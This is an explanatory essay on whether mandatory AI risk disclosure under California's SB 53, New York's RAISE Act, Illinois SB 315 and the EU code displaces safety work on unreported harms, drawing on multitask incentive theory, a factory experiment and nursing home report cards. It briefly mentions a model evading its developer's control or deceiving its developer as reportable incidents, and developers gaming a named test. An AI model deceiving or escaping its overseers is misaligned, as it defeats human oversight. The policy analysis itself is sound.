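# Whether mandatory disclosure of named AI evaluations draws effort away from unreported risks

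## What AI developers must disclose, and the question this raises

Frontier AI disclosure laws require companies that train the largest AI models to publish, or file with a government office, an account of how they assess certain dangers. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar ones. Developers that offer such models in the European Union have a similar duty under the EU's AI Act, which they can meet by following a code of practice. All four regimes concentrate on disasters involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The American laws don't require reports on other harms, such as a chatbot deepening a user's delusions or ranking job applicants unfairly. In other fields, economists have long worried that a firm required to report on one thing will neglect the rest. It isn't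 obvious that the same happens in AI, and there is little direct evidence.

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In some evaluations, testers put a fixed set of questions to the model and count the right answers. In others, they give it a task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. Red-teamers try to get around a model's safeguards, and uplift studies compare how well people do a job with and without the model's help. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives all of these, among others, as examples of suitable methods. Scores depend a lot on the set-up. A model with software tools and fifty attempts will usually beat the same model with one attempt and no tools, so a score means little unless the tester describes the conditions.

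A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In it, the developer typically promises to add safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches certain levels of capability, called thresholds. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests and safeguards. Large developers were publishing both before any law required it.

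### Which companies, and which harms

The three state laws use the same two-step definition of who is covered. A frontier developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the code's safety chapter applies to providers of those models.

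For the harms, the place to start is AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian statute, because New York and Illinois took over its definition almost word for word. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to take one of these forms:

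- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only harm from a single incident, so it excludes harm that reaches people one at a time, however many people it reaches. Because of its wording on human oversight, the second item also seems to exclude cases where a gang steers a model by hand through a hack or a fraud. Legislators also excluded information that is already publicly accessible in similar form from another source.

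The EU code, by contrast, requires every signatory to assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. According to ALLAI's (2025) analysis of the code, they start from a broad catalogue of risk types covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being, with examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The company draws up a list of risks from that catalogue and decides which are systemic for its model. A European regulator can therefore at least ask a developer why it left, say, discrimination off its list, whereas none of the American statutes gives an official a basis for asking.

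### Who picks the test and the threshold

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including cybersecurity for unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. The most relevant topic here is how the company defines and assesses the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" to identify a dangerous model. California's legislators let the company choose the test, the pass mark and the tester. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs by a few words, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them.

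The company must then follow its own framework. A developer that breaks its framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to publish a framework. Each test a company commits to is another promise it could break, so a cautious lawyer would advise committing to fewer tests, and would certainly advise against volunteering commitments on harms the statute doesn't mention. This is an inference from the statute's text. It is unknown whether anyone has given or taken such advice.

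At the time, SB 53 drew more criticism for weak enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has addressed part of this problem. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids the developer from tying the fee to the findings. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework.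 The act does not require the auditor to rerun any tests or judge whether the company chose good ones.

The EU code goes into more detail about method. Signatories must run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. An exception for risks that are not on the specified list bears directly on neglect. If tiers don't suit one of these risks, a signatory may use another criterion for what counts as acceptable. A developer must therefore set measurable tiers for the risk of biological weapons, but may, if it gives a reason, use another criterion for threats to democratic debate.

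Samwald and colleagues also prescribe much of the report's contents. A developer must supply all evaluation results that bear on the systemic risks, explain how it scored the evaluations and set up the model, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can see from the samples what each test was like, which makes it harder for a developer to hide that it chose a flattering test. The developer still chooses which tests to run.

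None of the four regimes requires a named evaluation, meaning a particular test whose result a developer must report, such as a given set of biology questions or a given hacking exercise. Each regime instead has named risks, which are categories of harm that developers must address in their disclosures. To address them, developers use self-chosen measures, meaning tests, thresholds or indicators that they select themselves. The question of how mandatory reporting of named evaluations affects other safety work is therefore partly about rules that nobody has written yet. In AI today, researchers can observe only the effect of naming risks.

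### What reaches the public, and what stays in a file

In all three states, a large developer must publish its framework and, with each new or substantially modified model, a transparency report. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

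Other material goes only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. It also reports "critical safety incidents", which are, roughly, catastrophic harm that has occurred, death or injury caused by the loss of control or theft of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Both filings are exempt from public records requests. In Illinois, the auditor's report is public in redacted form.

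The European arrangement gives the regulator more information than the public. Signatories must give the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and a full model report before the model goes on the market. They publish a summary at most, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. A researcher who counts only what developers publish will therefore miss much of what they report to the AI Office.

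| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | AI Office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Depends on the type of incident |
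| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

These fines, at least in the American columns, are small for firms with revenues above half a billion dollars, and a developer may care more about the publicity of a lawsuit. But the penalties apply to some subjects and not others, and the argument that developers will neglect unreported risks depends on that difference.

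The EU code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers have a reason to sign because regulators will take adherence as a sign of compliance with the AI Act, which spares companies paperwork and uncertainty. The drafters, however, wrote that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that declines to sign has the same duties under the Act and must show that it meets them in some other way. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

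### How settled the rules are

The American laws are new, and one of them changed before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the amendments brought the act closer to California's. She signed them in March 2026, and they replaced the original article entirely. The Illinois bill moved faster. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a log of the bill's progress, records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House within a week in May, and lists no House amendment. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

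Federal law could still override all three. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, and Hochul signed the New York act just over a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted. An executive order does not repeal a state statute, but it gives developers reason to think the statute may not last. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes active federal opposition to state frontier laws alongside an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks.

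In November 2026 California was still working out how to apply its law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with a Carnegie Endowment group led by Scott Singer, treats as open questions which companies the rules should cover, how much detail a framework needs, and how officials should sort incident reports. The group describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore has companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor. *Trust but Verify* offers guidance for officials and does not measure the law's effects. Some of the people involved in it have since moved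 to the California Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has ties to both the regulator and the companies being regulated.

Without new legislation, California seems unlikely to require a named evaluation through implementing rules. The state's emergency office may designate federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for its own, and the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions of who is covered, but neither power includes choosing tests. New York's new office has broader discretion, since it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples concern incidents and the submission of frameworks, so requiring a standard test would stretch the clause but might still be allowed. In Illinois, a developer may satisfy the whole act by meeting a federal standard that the state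 has designated as equivalent, so any test in that standard would in effect become part of the Illinois regime.

Several groups want something closer to common standards. California's legislators wrote in the preamble to SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but they did not standardise reporting in the law itself. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed that the federal government hold every published framework to minimum standards that define what is adequate, with independent checks. It has also called for public evaluation results and a procedure to stop deployments that violate clear standards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's own federal blueprint and counts severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports among the blueprint's most important requirements.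 It objects that the blueprint presents its requirements as a list of obligations, although they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

Two companies' results are comparable only if both ran the same test under much the same conditions. Anyone who seriously tries to make results comparable will therefore end up naming evaluations, whether or not the proposal mentions them.

### The worry, and the opposite expectation

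Suppose a developer has sixty people who test models and about six weeks before a release. The law requires a public summary of their work on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a false statement about any of these can bring a lawsuit. Nobody outside the company will notice if the testers spend less time on whether the model encourages eating disorders. Busy managers can let that work shrink even if they mean to do it well, because only the other work has a legal deadline.

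Public agencies may also come to focus on the risks that developers must disclose. The state offices will build their forms around catastrophic risk, hire staff who understand it, and write yearly reports about it, so legislators who read those reports will see the dangers that the forms cover. New York and Illinois let their agencies add other information they consider relevant to frontier model safety. But agencies can add only what they know about, and the mandatory filings won't include this other information.

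In economists' formal model of this, a worker who has several tasks but is rewarded for only some of them shifts effort towards those. Here, displacement means a fall in effort or results on an unreported matter caused by the duty to report on another. In a hypothetical AI case, a company moves five testers from self-harm conversations to biological weapons because it must summarise the biological work in its next transparency report, and its self-harm testing gets worse as a result.

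On the opposite view, the total amount of safety work isn't fixed. A company without an evaluation team has to build one, and the team's skills also apply to harms the company doesn't have to report. These skills include getting a model to show what it can really do, logging its behaviour, and telling a real refusal from a lucky one. SB 53 also requires internal governance, a process for responding to incidents, and a channel through which employees who work on these risks can raise concerns anonymously. A manager with a working incident process for cyberattacks would probably use it for a wave of fraud too. And since the company picks its own tests, it can choose ones that suit its models and revise them when they stop being informative, which weakens the usual objection to a fixed official target.

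All three states specified in their acts that the new duties do not relieve anyone of other legal obligations. A developer that discriminates or sells a defective product is still liable under the same laws as before. If those laws already create most of the pressure on developers to prevent everyday harms, a new duty about catastrophes may not change that pressure much.

Spillover is an improvement on an unreported risk caused by work on a reported one. For example, a monitor built to catch users who are preparing a cyberattack might also catch people running romance scams. Displacement and spillover can happen in the same company at the same time. If the monitor catches scams while the self-harm work is still missing its five testers, everyday harm could rise or fall overall.

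Gaming, which people often confuse with neglect, means improving a reported figure without improving what it is meant to measure. If a rule required every developer to publish its model's score on one standard set of questions about dangerous biology, where a low score counts as safe, a developer could train the model to refuse those questions and close paraphrases of them. The score would fall, but a determined user who asked in some other way would get as much help as before. Gaming of this kind leaves the reported risk unreduced, and it need not affect the unreported ones.

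Companies that choose their own measures can also game them by picking an easy test. This doesn't settle whether naming the test would be better overall, because a common test lets outsiders compare companies but gives those companies a fixed target to train against.

### Telling displacement from everything else

Suppose a researcher finds that developers tested less for self-harm in 2026 than in 2025, after SB 53 took effect. This could be displacement, but testing could also have fallen because newer models handled conversations about self-harm better, because developers cut costs everywhere, or because the work moved to product teams that don't write the system cards. The drop is displacement only if the disclosure requirements caused it, and a before-and-after comparison can't show that.

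Difference-in-differences is the usual remedy. The researcher compares the change in a group under a rule with the change in a group not under it:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

In an invented example, developers covered by a law spent 40 tester-weeks per model on self-harm before it and 30 after, a fall of 10. Similar developers outside the law went from 35 to 27, a fall of 8. The law's estimated effect is −10 − (−8) = −2 tester-weeks, so it accounts for at most two weeks of the fall, and most of the fall would have happened anyway.

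This comparison assumes that without the law, the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers check whether the groups moved together over several earlier years. If they didn't, subtracting one group's change from the other's won't isolate the law's effect.

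This method is hard to apply to frontier AI. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, and practically all of them do business in California, so the state's law covers practically the whole frontier. The remaining companies have less computing power or less revenue, and these differences determine how much safety testing a company does. The later dates in New York and Illinois don't help much, because the same firms will already have been following California's rules for a year or two. The baseline is also unclear, because the major developers had frameworks before the law, as the legislature acknowledges in AGORA's copy of the statute. Some of any shift towards the named risks may therefore have happened earlier and been counted as part of the baseline.

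Comparing staffing on a named risk and an unnamed risk within the same company cannot show whether the law drew effort away from the unnamed one. Suppose a developer has 20 testers on biological weapons, which the law names, and 20 on self-harm, which it does not. If the developer responds by moving five testers from self-harm to biological weapons, the teams become 25 and 15. If it instead hires ten new testers for biological weapons, they become 30 and 20. The gap between the teams grows by ten in both cases, even though self-harm testing loses a quarter of its staff in the first and none in the second. The comparison misses this difference because, in the first case, the law also changed the comparison group.

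Researchers need to measure the level of effort on the unreported risk, not just the gap between it and effort on reported risks, ideally over several years and including firms that the law doesn't cover. Staff numbers and testing hours would be adequate measures, but developers seldom publish either. What they do publish is a poor substitute, since a company can drop a chapter from its system card while the work continues, or keep the chapter when the work has shrunk to repeating last year's test. The question is easier to study in nursing homes, schools and mines, where the reporting rules are older, there are thousands of sites, and some of the unreported outcomes appear in records that the institutions being judged did not write.

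## How reporting one risk can change effort on another

The usual economic explanation for why a firm might neglect what it doesn't have to report began as a theory of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer (the principal) who wants several things from a worker (the agent) but can measure only some of them. In earlier models the worker had a single task, so a higher reward for results increased effort but made the worker's income less certain. With two tasks, a higher reward for one also draws the worker's attention away from the other.

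Their main example was an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that appear on standardised exams and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

### The multitask model

The agent decides how much effort to put into each task, and bears a private cost that rises with effort. The employer can't see the effort, only a measure of it that includes some random error, and for some tasks there is no measure at all. The wage is a fixed sum plus a commission on each measured result. The agent then works on each task until the last bit of effort costs as much as it earns:

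commission on a task = marginal cost of effort on that task

A higher commission on a measured task can reduce or increase effort on an unmeasured one, depending on how the two tasks interact. If more work on one makes work on the other harder, as when both have to fit into the same school day, the tasks are substitutes, and the higher commission draws effort away from the unmeasured task. If more work on one makes the other easier, as when a teacher can reuse material from one lesson in the next, the tasks are complements. The higher commission then increases effort on both, and the employer should set it higher than if the tasks were unrelated.

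An agent's response to a given commission depends only on how demanding the agent finds the work. Pupils may get more out of grammar if they can also think critically, which affects how much the school values each skill but not how a teacher responds.

Holmstrom and Milgrom focus mostly on an extreme case, in which the agent cares how much total effort he makes but not how it is divided between tasks. For example, a homeowner may be able to check whether a builder finishes on time but not measure care or helpful advice. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all of the builder's effort to punctuality. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus, even though punctuality is easy to measure.

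That result depends on the model's assumption that people will work willingly up to a limit, so the builder takes some care even without extra pay. The same assumption matters for disclosure laws because a firm can cut unreported safety work only if it was already doing that work for its own reasons.

Under a disclosure law, the firm is the agent, and the commission is any benefit it gets from doing well on the reported risk, such as keeping a customer or avoiding a lawsuit. The law itself provides no reward, so if nobody reads the reports and no official acts on them, the commission is zero and the model predicts no change in effort on either reported or unreported risks.

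People can game a measure without taking effort away from other work. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils answers to the statewide tests of basic skills. Doing so need not have taken time from anything else she taught.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm puts effort *a* into a risk it must report and effort *b* into one it need not. It gains *p* for each unit of *a* and *q* for each unit of *b*. The second gain isn't zero, because the firm still worries about product liability and bad press, and its staff may care about the harm. Its costs are:

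cost = ½a² + ½b² + γab

The two squared terms mean that each kind of work gets harder to expand the more of it the firm does. The last term contains γ (gamma), which describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. The firm picks *a* and *b* to make pa + qb − cost as large as possible, so it expands each until the marginal gain equals the marginal cost:

p = a + γb

q = b + γa

The second equation gives b = q − γa. Putting that into the first gives p = a + γq − γ²a, and the same steps work for *b*:

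a = (p − γq) / (1 − γ²)

b = (q − γp) / (1 − γ²)

These formulas hold as long as γ lies between −1 and 1 and neither answer is negative.

In a safety team, γ is positive when work on both risks needs the same scarce resources. The same people might write the biological weapons tests and the self-harm tests, run them on the same reserved computers, and wait for the same manager to read the results. γ is negative when work on one risk produces tools or knowledge that help with the other. Its value probably differs between pairs of risks, since a chemist's work on nerve agent tests seems unlikely to help with tests for eating disorders.

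Let both gains start at 1, and let disclosure raise *p* to 1.5 while *q* stays the same.

| γ | Reported work *a*, before → after | Unreported work *b*, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 |

The starting levels differ because shared tools make all the work easier and shared bottlenecks make it harder, so only the changes along each row matter. With γ = 0.5, reported work doubles and unreported work halves. The firm's total effort still rises, from 1.33 to 1.67, so displacement can happen even when a firm puts more total effort into safety. With γ = −0.5, the same rule produces spillover, meaning that unreported work rises too.

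Disclosure can make people safer even if it reduces unreported work, so evidence of that reduction is not enough to show that disclosure did damage. With γ = 0.5, the firm adds 0.67 units of reported work (*a*) and drops 0.33 units of unreported work (*b*). Total harm rises only if a unit of *b* prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of *a*. In general, each extra unit of *a* displaces γ units of *b*, so a unit of *b* must prevent more than 1/γ times as much harm, which is 1.25 times at γ = 0.8 and 5 times at γ = 0.2. This ratio would be very hard to estimate for AI, because it requires comparing a small chance of mass death with frequent harm to individuals.

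Stronger liability for unreported harms would raise *q*. If *q* is 1.5 instead of 1, *b* falls from 1.33 to 1 when *p* rises to 1.5. The drop is still 0.33, but that is a quarter of the unreported work instead of half. So ordinary liability law makes the drop proportionally smaller but doesn't remove it, at least with this cost function. If *q* starts at 1, it would have to rise to 1.25 as *p* rises to 1.5 to keep *b* at 0.67. That could happen if journalists who read about a firm's weapons testing began asking what else it tests. If instead *p* rises to 2 and *q* stays at 1, the firm stops the unreported work altogether.

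### When the safety budget is fixed

So far the firm has been free to choose its total effort, a + b. Suppose instead that its board fixes the total, so the firm can only reallocate effort. Each unit of effort added to the reported risk must then come from the unreported one. With γ = 0.5 and the total held at 1.33, *b* falls to 0.17, half its value when the total could grow.

The change is more striking for complements. With γ = −0.5 and the total held at 4, *b* falls from 2 to 1.83, whereas it would rise to 2.33 if the total could vary. Shared tools don't protect unreported work if the firm won't pay anyone to use them. Because each unit added to *a* is now taken from *b*, total harm rises whenever a unit of *b* prevents more harm than a unit of *a*.

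A larger budget helps, but it may have to be much larger. With γ = 0.5, the total would have to grow by three-quarters, from 1.33 to 2.33, for the firm to keep *b* at its old level. If the firm chose the total itself, it would raise it only to 1.67.

Budgets are harder to change over six weeks than over two years. A developer can't train new testers before next month's release, but it can hire them for a later one. Displacement should therefore be worst just after a rule takes effect and ease if the firm expands its team, so a researcher who looks only at the first year might overstate the lasting effect. The extra effort can also come out of production instead of other safety work, as some of it seems to have done in American mines.

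Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also lets the employer divide tasks between workers. The employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure ones to another, with weak incentives. A developer could copy this by giving everyday harms their own team and budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn, though, that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. For example, a production worker can always trade care for speed, because making an object involves both. Separate teams at a developer also answer to the same executives, who feel pressure from the disclosure law and can later cut the budget for everyday harms.

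### An experiment in Chinese factories

Holmstrom and Milgrom supported their theory mostly with facts about contracts. In American fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that chains avoid such incentives because a manager rewarded for this month's sales would neglect the restaurant's long-run value. The contracts fit that explanation, but they aren't direct evidence that managers with sales incentives neglect long-run value.

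Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested for this neglect directly. They ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 at five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian, with 126 workers who packed clocks, assembled alarms or did similar simple jobs. Managers counted each worker's output but checked the quality of at most 5 per cent of the goods. They kept no record of who had made which piece, so workers risked little by being careless. The researchers secretly hired inspectors who checked every piece and traced it to its maker. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

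Each session began with a baseline period of three to eight hours. The researchers then sent a random half of the workers a letter offering a bonus for every piece above an hourly target. On average the target was 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40 per cent of base pay. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the two halves swapped, so the researchers could compare each worker with herself.

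The bonus led workers to make more pieces and take less care over them. Compared with the letter alone, it raised hourly output by 16 per cent and, by Hong and colleagues' estimate, the defect rate by 72 per cent.

The 72 per cent figure seems less certain than the direction of the effect. A quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record to estimate a percentage change. Without this adjustment, defects averaged 1.2 per cent of the possible number under the letter and 1.6 per cent under the bonus, a rise of about a third. The researchers report that their conclusions hold with the unadjusted rates and with other added numbers.

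Speed alone doesn't seem to explain the extra defects. The encouraging letter raised output by 9 per cent over the baseline, and comparisons of the same workers at different times showed no significant rise in defects. So the workers could go somewhat faster without getting sloppier, but they did get sloppier when they were paid for speed. Even then, they produced more after subtracting defective work, just as the overall result in the worked example can improve while unreported work falls.

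Almost all of this came from workers on a fixed hourly wage. Their output rose by 29 per cent relative to the letter, and the bonus was associated with a 97 per cent higher defect rate. Workers already paid per item increased output by under 4 per cent, with no significant change in defects. In the published version of the experiment, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also report a significant trade-off only for workers on fixed pay.

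Hong and colleagues explain the gap by suggesting that people on piece rates were already working close to their limit. In the worked example above, each step up in *p* has the same effect wherever it starts. Hong and colleagues assume instead that marginal costs rise more and more steeply, so the same bonus changes a worker's effort less if she already has a reason to hurry. But the researchers didn't assign the pay systems at random, and the jobs differed between factories, so another difference between the factories might explain the gap.

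If the explanation is right, the major AI developers, which had safety frameworks before any law required them, may resemble the piece-rate workers, for whom one more incentive changed little. A company that had never published a framework would be more like the flat-rate workers.

The experiment also helps explain why earlier studies often found little or no trade-off. In many of them, someone was watching the unrewarded task. Hossain and List had run an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, where managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality. Another team paid referees at an economics journal to report faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors got slightly shorter.

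Hong and colleagues suggest that an employer who can't reward every part of a job should at least try to observe, and perhaps publicise, the unrewarded parts. Outsiders can do some of this for AI. Anyone with access to a released chatbot can check how it answers a suicidal user, and families can sue. But outsiders can't see how many people tested the chatbot before release, or how models used only inside the company behave. A factory worker responding to a day's bonus is also very different from a regulated company with lawyers and a five-year plan, so I'd take the experiment as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a guide to its size in AI.

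### Announcing the test or keeping it secret

A regulator that can check only a few things can also choose not to announce them in advance. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when this helps, using police patrols as a metaphor for school exams.

In an invented example, police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and they fine drivers $200 for each watched mile on which they speed. If the police hide, a driver has a one-in-ten chance of being fined for speeding on any given mile, so the average fine is $20 a mile. A driver who gains $10 a mile from speeding will slow down for the whole road, while one who gains $30 will speed all the way. If the police announce where they are, both drivers will slow down for those 10 miles and speed on the other 90. Announcing therefore reduces the distance over which the first driver obeys the limit from 100 miles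 to 10, and increases it for the second from zero to 10.

Exams work the same way, with the difficulty of learning in place of the gain from speeding. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find it hard to comply, so a school should tell pupils who struggle exactly what the test requires. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if they don't know what will come up. Teaching to the test means these pupils learn less, but pupils who struggle might otherwise learn nothing.

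Police can also vary their effort over time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that random periods of heavier surveillance can be part of the best strategy for keeping crime down. A safety agency could similarly examine one harm intensively this year and another the next.

Naming an AI evaluation in advance is like announcing which stretch of road the police will patrol. Suppose an agency could run only 4 of 40 possible tests on each model, with a $1 million fine for failing one. If it kept its choice secret, the expected fine for neglecting any one harm would be $100,000. If fixing each harm cost more than that, a developer considering only the fines would neglect all 40. The agency would then do better to announce the four tests, which would raise the expected fine for neglecting each of those harms to $1 million. Secrecy would work better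 if penalties were much larger or if failing a test seriously damaged a company's reputation.

### Hiding the weights

Lazear's regulator can't test everything, but Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, considered a principal who can measure every task and may hide how much each one counts. Jeremy Bentham had a similar idea in 1830, when he argued that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would pick. The *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools, by contrast, used published weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median entrance score, or created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

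The model has two tasks. The agent finds one of them easier, and only the agent knows which. Effort on the harder task is λ (lambda) times as burdensome, and the principal wants both done. If the principal openly gives the tasks equal weight, the agent puts all its effort into the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would fix this, but the principal doesn't know which task that is. Letting agents choose between contracts doesn't solve the problem either, because at least one type of agent will pick the contract that pays extra for the task it already finds easier.

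Under the opaque scheme, the principal tosses a coin after the agent has done the work, and the result decides which task counts for more. An agent who dislikes risk will spread effort across both tasks as a kind of insurance. In the simplest version only the winning task earns anything, and the gap between the two efforts is:

gap = ln(λ) / (rβ)

Here *r* is the agent's dislike of risk and β is the reward per unit of result. With λ = 1.2, β = 1 and *r* = 1, the agent puts 0.31 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. With *r* = 4, the split is 0.23 and 0.19. If the weights were equal and disclosed, an agent bearing the same total burden of effort would put 0.45 units into the easier task and none into the harder one.

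To get this balance, the principal has to pay the agent more, because the agent now faces a coin toss on top of the usual measurement errors. Relying more heavily on one measure also means that errors in the two measures no longer average out. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better if the principal knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough, or if the principal doesn't care enough about balance. Hidden weights are better when balance matters and the agent only slightly prefers one task. They are also better when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the measures are accurate, or when errors in the two measures tend to move together.

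Large AI developers fit this only in part. They know better than any official which tests they can pass with little effort. But the American fines are too small for such companies to insure against, so hidden weights would need bigger stakes to work. In a disclosure regime, companies also can't plan for a secret standard, the public can't use it to compare them, and a secret test stops being secret once a developer has seen it.

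Keeping tests secret also can't make developers work on a harm that nobody can measure. A developer will prepare for an unannounced self-harm test only if the agency might really run one, just as a driver slows down on an empty road only because there might be a patrol.

### Where to expect displacement

The theory predicts a fall in unreported work when these conditions hold together:

- Customers, courts or officials act on the reports, so that the firm has more to gain from the reported risk than it had before.
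- The firm was not already working near its limit on the reported risk.
- The firm was doing some unreported work that it could cut.
- Both kinds of work need the same people or equipment, and the firm doesn't expand them enough or draw on production instead.
- Outsiders can't easily see the unreported result or trace it to the firm.

If the work shares tools and the budget can grow, the theory predicts spillover rather than displacement. A case with no displacement therefore counts against the theory only if the conditions for displacement were present. Researchers rarely have a direct measure of how far two tasks compete, but they can make a reasonable guess where the same staff do both. In a nursing home, for example, the same nurse may treat a resident's pressure sores, which the public report card covers, and help her eat, which the report card may not cover. Economists have used American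 report cards to test the model.

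## Nursing home report cards in the United States

In 2002 the US government began publishing health scores for nearly every nursing home, covering a few conditions such as pain and pressure sores. The scores left out most of what makes a home good or bad to live in. One group of researchers later found that unreported care mostly improved after the scores appeared, while another researcher found that it got worse.

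### What the government published

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency behind public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, ran the Nursing Home Quality Initiative. It began with a pilot in Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Ohio, Rhode Island and Washington. The federal health department, HHS (2002), announced the pilot on 24 April and presented the scores as information for people choosing care. According to KFF Health News' *CMS Releases Quality Data on Nursing Homes in Six States*, the pilot covered more than 2,500 homes and nine measures. On 12 November CMS extended the scheme to nearly 17,000 homes nationwide.

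CMS's *Nursing Home Quality Initiative Overview* (2003) lists the measures in the national version. For long-stay residents, CMS published the percentages who had lost ability in basic daily tasks, had infections, were in pain, had pressure sores, and were in physical restraints. For short-stay residents, most of whom were recovering after a hospital stay, it published the percentages who had delirium, were in pain, and walked as well as before or better. CMS counted these as ten measures because it published the figures for pressure sores and delirium both with and without an adjustment for homes that admit frailer people.

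The pilot also measured weight loss, but CMS dropped that measure before the national launch after consulting experts and other interested groups. Until November, a home's scores in the six pilot states therefore reflected, at least roughly, whether staff helped residents eat. The scores after that did not.

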